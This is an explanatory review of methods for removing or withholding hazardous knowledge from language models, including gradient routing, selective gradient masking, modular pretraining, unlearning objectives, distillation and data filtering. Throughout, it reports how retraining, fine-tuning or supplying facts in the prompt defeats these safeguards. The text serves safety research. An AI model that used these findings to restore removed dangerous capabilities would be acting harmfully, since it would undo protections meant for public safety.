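*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether a model can rebuild an algorithm after unlearning it. The model gets a programming problem that requires an algorithm as efficient as the one it unlearned, a Python interpreter to try out its code, and in some conditions a hint. The models kept substantial coding ability after unlearning, so they still had general skills that might let them rebuild the algorithm. A success would be hard to interpret, however, because the model could be recalling part of the algorithm. Testing a model that had never trained on it would provide clearer evidence.

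Skills made up of common, general abilities should be the easiest to rebuild. Hacking is a good example, and deception may be another, since it draws on understanding what other people know and telling a consistent story. A model can learn both from novels, news reports and history books. Improving those general abilities also improves the withheld skill, so a mask that works for one model may not be enough for its successor.

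Arbitrary facts that appear nowhere else should be the hardest. If a phone number is unrelated to anything in the remaining text, then

$$P(\text{number} \mid \text{remaining text}) = P(\text{number})$$

and even a perfect reasoner could only guess. For a random four-digit code, that means one chance in ten thousand. Paris was different because thousands of distances depended on where it was.

Treutlein and colleagues make a similar distinction for functions. Their models could work out $x$ from $f(x)$ after training only to work out $f(x)$ from $x$. Earlier work had found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A when A and B are new names with an arbitrary connection. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that functions were easier because they were simple rules and the models could already invert such rules.

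Most subjects include some knowledge that a model can infer from related subjects and some that it can't. A model that knows biology and chemistry might work out why blocked blood flow damages tissue, but not which brand name belongs to which drug or what dose a manual recommends. Masking medical text should therefore be better at keeping a model from learning names and doses than general principles. Hacking draws so much on ordinary programming that a developer who wanted to prevent it by masking might have to mask much of the programming text as well.

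## Confining the training signal to parameters that can be deleted

A developer can keep the full loss on text from the forget domain, here medicine, instead of masking it, and let that text update only a small part of the network chosen in advance. The model can then learn medicine in that part during training, and the developer deletes the part when training ends.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. In gradient routing, the developer multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask that depends on the text, usually 0 or 1. If $a$ is the list of numbers a layer has computed and $m$ is the mask, the program replaces $a$ with

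$$m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" keeps a value but lets no gradient through it. The sum always equals $a$, so the model's predictions don't change. Only the entries where $m$ is 1 pass a gradient back to the weights that produced them.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the correct next token was "California", they let the gradient reach only one of the numbers in the model's internal state through most of the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento as well as California, though the researchers had not restricted the gradient for any of the others.

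They then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. They retrained the model briefly on web pages to repair it, and then on two biology texts. The lasting effect was small, with the loss still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web pages. Leaving the routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the biology figure, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict those tokens.

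### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In their 254-million-parameter model, this is one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They also sort the training text into three groups, because a classifier is sure about some documents and unsure about others.

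1. On text labelled as forget domain, the whole network makes the prediction. The program computes all the gradients but sets those outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
2. On text labelled as retain domain, the program sets the reserved weights to zero before the model makes its prediction. The rest of the network has to manage without them, and only the rest learns.
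3. On unlabelled text, the program masks nothing and the whole network learns.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Step 2 prepares the network for the deletion, because without it the rest of the network could learn to depend on the reserved part for ordinary text.

A labelled biology article therefore changes none of the weights that the developer keeps. Loss masking is more permissive because the unmasked words in a medical article still train the whole network, and the gradients from those words flow back through the masked words.

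### Where the mask goes

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the numbers a layer computes, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves. The difference matters in an MLP layer, which has two sets of weights. It computes $h = f(W_1x)$ and then $y = W_2h$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $y$, the gradients for the two sets of weights are

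$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = g\,h^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \big[(W_2^\top g)\odot f'(W_1x)\big]\,x^\top$$

Masking the activations $h$ sets entries of $W_2^\top g$ to zero, which keeps forget-domain text from updating $W_1$. But that factor doesn't appear in the gradient for $W_2$, so the text still updates $W_2$. A neuron that responds to plants would keep responding to the same words, but biology text could still change which terms it promotes. SGTM discards the gradients for both $W_1$ and $W_2$.

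Masking activations also cuts off the gradient to earlier layers, so even the reserved weights there get a distorted signal. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, a co-author called masking activations "far more aggressive" than masking at the weights and said the team was considering a change.

Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on Wikipedia. The activation-masking version trained so inefficiently that it ended with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training. They also tried SGTM but let forget-domain text update $W_2$ and the matching weights in the attention layers. That model did better on the retained subjects, but for a given loss on those subjects, it kept more knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. We would expect this if activation masking leaks through the second set of weights.

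### Absorption

No classifier finds all the forget-domain text. Under loss masking, a missed passage trains the whole network like any other text. Gradient routing masks nothing on unlabelled text, so a missed passage could train the whole network there too, but in practice it seems to train mostly the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved part, and that these features then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

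A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose its output on the forget domain is $a + b$, where $a$ is reserved and $b$ is not. Both start at 0 and the right output is 1. Labelled text moves only $a$, while missed text moves $a$ and $b$ equally, in proportion to the remaining error. If the classifier misses a share $u$ of the text, spread evenly through training, $b$ grows $u$ times as fast as $a$. Both stop when they add up to 1, so

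$$b = \frac{u}{1+u}$$

If the classifier misses 1% of the text, $b$ ends at about 0.01, and if it misses 20%, $b$ ends at about 0.17. Only $b$ remains after the developer deletes $a$. Under loss masking there is no $a$ to reduce the error, so the missed text keeps raising $b$ until $b$ reaches 1. This takes longer when the classifier misses less text.

Absorption depends on the reserved part helping to predict the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through only one module per layer. The module for general text processed all the unlabelled examples alone, so it learned from them.

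Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. They fed it new stories with nothing masked and measured the gradient in each part of the network relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved part than in the rest, and English stories produced smaller ones.

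This evidence is incomplete. In the rest of the network, the gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English, so judging by size alone, the kept weights should learn a good deal from Spanish text that the labeling missed. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they left that question for later work. They also took their measurements on a finished model trained with perfect labels. Early in training, the reserved part would not yet have learned any Spanish, so it would have no features for absorbing the missed text.

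### Removing Spanish

The researchers took stories from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, and machine-translated them into Spanish. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on about 1.2 billion tokens and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

With perfect labels, filtering out the Spanish data removed the model's Spanish about as well as SGTM did and left its English better. When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish, about 7 million tokens, filtering became noticeably less effective, while SGTM's loss on Spanish stayed close to that of a perfectly filtered model. SGTM's English was about as good as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Its loss on Spanish was still higher when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal English, so its weaker English doesn't explain its poor Spanish. SGTM lost little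 of its effect even when the labels missed 20% of the Spanish. Its advantage over filtering was largest when the simulated classifier identified between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

To put a number on what gets through, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, then found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as SGTM:

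$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{Spanish tokens that SGTM saw without a label}}$$

At a 20% miss rate, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Loss masking should have a leakage of at least about 1, because every missed token contributes fully to the loss and the model also reads the masked tokens.

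Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 at miss rates of up to 40%. This is encouraging because larger models can learn more from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found, however, that filtering can also withstand noisy labels given enough pretraining compute. The largest model tested was only eight times the size of the smallest, and far smaller than any model that could be dangerous. The leakage figures also come from losses without the calibration that Shilov and colleagues used elsewhere, so they may understate leakage.

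### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment had realistic labelling errors. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article a topic, so biology in an article about medicine or farming went unlabelled. Articles classed as biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

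They converted each final loss into a compute penalty, the share of an untreated model's training compute that one could skip and still reach the same loss. A 99% penalty is a hundredfold slowdown, and a 95% penalty is a twentyfold slowdown.

| Treatment | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
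| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the untreated one. All the models trained for equally long, so the filtered ones trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology. SGTM still processes the biology articles, and Shilov and colleagues put its penalty on general knowledge at 5% in one part of their paper and 6% in another.

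SGTM therefore removed the most biology and kept much more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The weak filter kept even more of both and also did better on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare checkpoints with equal loss on the retained subjects, where SGTM always has the higher biology loss. That comparison might convince a developer who can train for longer, but one with a fixed budget would have to value the extra forgetting highly to choose SGTM. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

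The method also weakened the model before the deletion, which matters to a developer who wants to keep the full version for vetted biologists. With the reserved part still in place, the penalty on biology was 85%, because a small part of the network had to learn the subject alone. Reserving more neurons and letting biology text update the embeddings and some other shared weights cut this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%.

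### How quickly the biology came back

Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until it matched the untreated model's biology loss.

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to a finished model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was about seven times as hard to reverse as RMU, but no harder than strict filtering and barely harder than weak filtering. Part of its small lead over weak filtering may come from the SGTM model having less general knowledge. When the researchers started from less-trained filtered models whose general knowledge matched SGTM's, SGTM and weak filtering took about equally long to reverse. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The case for SGTM over filtering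 therefore rests less on durability than on how much neighbouring knowledge it keeps and how well it works when labels are missed.

Ninety-two million tokens is about two thirds of all the biology in the original training data. The comparison didn't include a loss-masked model. Rathi and Radford's relearning figures can't supply the missing result, because document filtering was only slightly harder to reverse than RMU in their experiment.

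The experiments used biology on Wikipedia and Spanish in children's stories as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and the models were too small to test dangerous abilities meaningfully. Biology probably also made up a larger share of the training text than dangerous material would in practice. Deleting weights can't stop a user from putting the missing facts in the prompt. Data filtering has the same weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it.

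### Larger models with removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive domain. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology text always updated the virology module and updated the shared weights about half the time. This reduces isolation but improves the model's performance on virology when the module is on. The developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run produces sixteen versions of the model.

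With complete labels, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its domain out of the training data. It also resisted fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens from the domain about as well. When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM did better than filtering. They compared the two by compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to first reach the same loss. On the removed domains, where lower is better, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

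This supports absorption at a larger scale, but 0.60 is still weak in absolute terms, because the model predicted text from the forbidden domains as well as an ordinary model did three fifths of the way through training. A real classifier might also miss almost all of one branch of virology, and training on the labelled text might then not produce the features needed to absorb that branch. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors and how to turn such a model into an assistant as open questions. They also say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

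As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed domains. The larger models still performed better on those domains than the smaller ones did. The researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. The largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attributed to their settings.

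GRAM loses most of its advantage over simpler methods when the corpus is fully labelled. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model on filtered data and then training a separate LoRA adapter on each sensitive domain. The adapters worked less well than GRAM's modules when several were active at once. With half the labels missing, the adapters' ratio was 0.85, the same as for filtering.

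*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that blocks no gradients to the shared weights. The paper's billion-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia, has 500 shared neurons in each MLP layer and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about 6 million articles activates its own fixed, pseudo-random set of 100 neurons from the pool. All text updates the shared neurons, so when a fact appears in only one article, updates from other articles keep disturbing what the shared neurons have learned about it. The article's own neurons are disturbed less and learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to learn from.

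Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles repeat. That suits a publisher's takedown request, but removing medical knowledge would require assigning all medical text to one set of neurons, because most medical facts appear in many places. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood a retraining attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes another variant that groups the training text by meaning, without labels, and uses gradient routing with separate blocks of parameters.

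### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods all require the developer to set up the removable parts before pretraining. Finding the right part afterwards is much harder. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried four ways of locating a capability in finished models, and each either failed to beat untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results.

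In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move the hazardous knowledge into new parameters. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that the router picks unusually often for hazardous text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to its own experts. The developer then deletes the new experts.

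The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instruction data, with the life sciences left out.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
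| The same, fine-tuned with the experts temporarily restored | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in place, because the original experts and the attention layers had learned it during pretraining. Most of the initial drop in scores came from RMU, but the deletion made the drop last longer, since the models that had only RMU regained most of the points they had lost.

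Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where the developer puts the experts back, fine-tunes the full model and deletes them again before release. The experts then absorb much of the biology that fine-tuning revives. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the fifth row is closer to what an outsider could achieve. In that row, fine-tuning on data that contained no life science raised scores to between 56% and 65%, and an attacker would presumably use biology data.

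## Unlearning after training compared with never learning

Fine-tuning reversed much of RMU's unlearning in Jin and colleagues' models, and other unlearning methods have been similarly fragile. Unlearning remains attractive because it costs far less than a new pretraining run, and because a developer may discover only after training that a model knows something it shouldn't. *Pristine Models* (2026) says that developers of image generators may also discover unwanted concepts only after training, even though its own method of keeping concepts out during training harmed image quality less than removing them afterwards.

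### What the main methods optimise

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training backwards on forget-domain text. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. This is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the text less likely.

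The objective has no minimum, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Like the penalty in IF-Guide, it pushes hardest on text the model has already stopped producing, and the updates damage whatever else uses the same weights. General ability soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. To limit the damage, developers usually add the ordinary loss on retain-domain text, a variant known as gradient difference.

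Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\beta$ for an adjustable setting, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was originally:

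| Probability relative to the original model | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With $\beta$ at 1, NPO almost stops lowering the text's probability once it has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. On TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, NPO combined with a retain loss gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled when it had to forget a tenth.

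Gradient ascent and NPO act only on the probabilities of particular texts, so a network can satisfy either one by suppressing an answer that it still computes. RMU acts on the hidden states instead. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

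Here $h(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the original model's state there, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far the states should move along $u$. The second term keeps the states on retain-domain text close to those of the original model.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that somebody's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. RMU pushes the hidden states for both parents towards the same vector. If both reach it, the later layers receive identical input and can't produce a different job for each parent. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that this steering makes the model less confident about its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

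An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, used a direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of a random one. This method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing scores 25%, while general exam accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states couldn't recover the knowledge, but a method that scrambles hidden states would defeat such classifiers even if the facts were still in the weights.

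### Retraining on some facts to test for others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test for facts that remain in the weights after unlearning. It defines removal by considering how the weights would differ if a fact were different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and the original model's weights would have been slightly different if it had been founded in 1949. If unlearning has removed the date, the resulting weights should contain no information about which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ is zero, where $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning and $Y$ is the answer.

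Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so the test approximates it in three steps:

1. Collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and make the model unlearn all of them.
2. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
3. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Their data include the facts that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Relearning the first fact doesn't help a model work out the second. If the retrained model can still date Pac-Man, the date must have already been in its weights, and retraining only reversed a general tendency to withhold answers that unlearning had created for both facts.

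Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions without the overlapping ones. The model retrained on 628 multiple-choice questions and answered 157 others. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. To measure the result they used

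$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. That slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses also gets some answers right. For instance, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived unlearning. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

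The test doesn't always give this result. In a fourth collection, the researchers invented people with random birth years, taught the model those years by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. RMU again failed, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years got at most 31.2% right after the same retraining, so little of the knowledge can have remained. Recently fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that handle both images and text, where pretrained knowledge faded more slowly. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may therefore overstate how well unlearning works in practice.

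The 31.2% figure matters because retraining can teach a model how to answer the held-out questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and it got significantly better at questions about others. It can't have remembered those authors, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. On such a dataset, recovery after retraining would not show that the model had kept the knowledge it was supposed to unlearn.

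The birthdays pass this check. The historical dates are harder to check because every comparable model has been trained on text about them. But stray patterns are unlikely to explain nearly complete recovery in three collections.

The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model like this by training it to hide some birthdays and keep others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test still worked. The test doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide programming into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

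The same test would suit loss masking, though none of the masking experiments has used it. Low output biases can hide what a masked model has learned about medicine. Retraining the model on some medical facts would make medical words likely again, and questions about unrelated medical facts would then show what it had picked up from reading.

### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items substantially restored the rest. In most cases, even retraining on harmless data brought back some knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out that this should ideally not happen in a model that had never seen the material.

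Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's hidden states on forget-domain text vary mostly along a few directions, which many examples share. Unlearning mainly changes the states along those directions, and retraining mainly changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses after $T$ steps is about

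$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 1 for a major direction and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps reverse 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the major directions before computing the unlearning loss. They repeated the held-out-facts test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cyberattacks. The original model answered 57.6% of these questions correctly.

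| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General exam questions (original: 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Best combination using minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

This is a large improvement, and it came with almost no loss of general knowledge. It is less certain that the facts are gone. The method is designed to make its changes where retraining has little effect, so the model might score low after retraining even if information remains in the weights. A low score is still useful to a developer who mainly wants relearning to be difficult, provided other kinds of training don't restore the knowledge more easily.

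Results also depend on the question format. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve methods and finds that models with the same multiple-choice score can differ significantly when they have to write out answers.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of this work shouldn't be called unlearning. They would reserve the word for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. By that standard, gradient ascent and NPO only suppress outputs, and RMU obscures internal states. This stricter definition is clearer, but it doesn't specify whether to compare the two models' weights or only their behaviour. That choice matters a great deal when measuring how much training a model needs to relearn what was removed.

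### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built two models that behaved alike but relearned at different speeds. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' probabilities almost matched.

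The bilingual model's outputs now showed no more Korean ability than the oracle's. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three models had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so behavioural tests alone couldn't have predicted which would learn Korean quickly.

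Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and then trained a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning was poor, as in a parallel experiment on arithmetic, where RMU had left the model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

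Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to erase. The damaged network then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained skills. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal last longer but requires more training. At the strongest setting, the final model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, but used 60 to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

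That saving is relative to a second pretraining run. Training on everything and then using this method takes as much compute as 1.6 to 1.8 pretraining runs, whereas filtering from the beginning takes one run. The method is more worthwhile for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones, since they can add the unlearning step with little extra compute.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on general exam questions fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect undertraining, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

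In the oracle experiment, the fresh network received Korean text as input throughout its training, yet relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had received none. Its training targets on that text came from a model with no Korean ability, so they contained little information about which word came next. Unwanted text in the input may therefore do little harm when none of the prediction targets in it teach anything. Masking every token in a document has the same effect as deleting it, because the document then produces no gradient. A partly masked document still contains real targets, which probably teach the model about the masked words.

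### Leaving the documents out

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest test of withholding knowledge from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons, and used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous details.

A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. The strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from the final stage, where developers concentrate high-quality text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, it sent suspicious documents to a classifier and dropped only those the classifier rejected, 4.96% of the total.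 Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

On fill-in questions about the withheld biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the untreated model but higher than models treated after training with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles internal states when the topic to be forgotten comes up. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general ability, as measured by exam questions outside biology and tests of common sense and language.

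The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from the withheld subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the withheld biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

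The filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment caught up after far less fine-tuning, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi measured catching up by the loss on medical articles, and a model can reach the target loss long before it can answer medical questions. The subject in *Deep Ignorance* was also narrower, so related text may have taught the model less about it.

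Three hundred million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and EleutherAI's researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think suitable data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to build, and they cover only fairly harmless material.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but when given them, they did well, as did the untreated model.

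Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because it disrupted how the model read the abstract. No combination of defenses worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

A filtered model can use an abstract because understanding it takes mostly general skills, such as following a scientific argument and finding the relevant sentence. Loss masking preserves those skills too. A masked model has also been trained with text from the forget domain in its context, and has received gradients for using that text to predict the words that follow. It should therefore be at least as good as a filtered model at using a dangerous document in the prompt, and quite possibly better. Nobody has tested this for dangerous knowledge, but the masked models that recognised toxic comments better than untreated ones suggest the same.

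Masking might still affect how such a model answers. It could pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test but avoid the technical words in a written answer, much as the masked model avoided authors' names even when the question contained them. This would offer little protection if a paraphrase were enough to help the user. Token removal should protect better, since a model has more trouble interpreting words it has never seen, though it would still understand the general English around them.

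Whether it helps for a model to read unwanted text may depend on what the developer wants to prevent. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not from picking up tendencies such as writing toxic text, which need no such knowledge. Other researchers had found that models sometimes resist harmful requests better after seeing harmful data in training. If EleutherAI's researchers are right, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues had good reason to let their model read toxic language, but that reason doesn't apply to text about pathogens.

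### Unlearning while the model is still learning

A developer can also use an unlearning objective during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi do this in their main method, DETER. They remove medical documents from the corpus and take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

For their largest model, of about a billion parameters, they compared the number of PubMed tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss:

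| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

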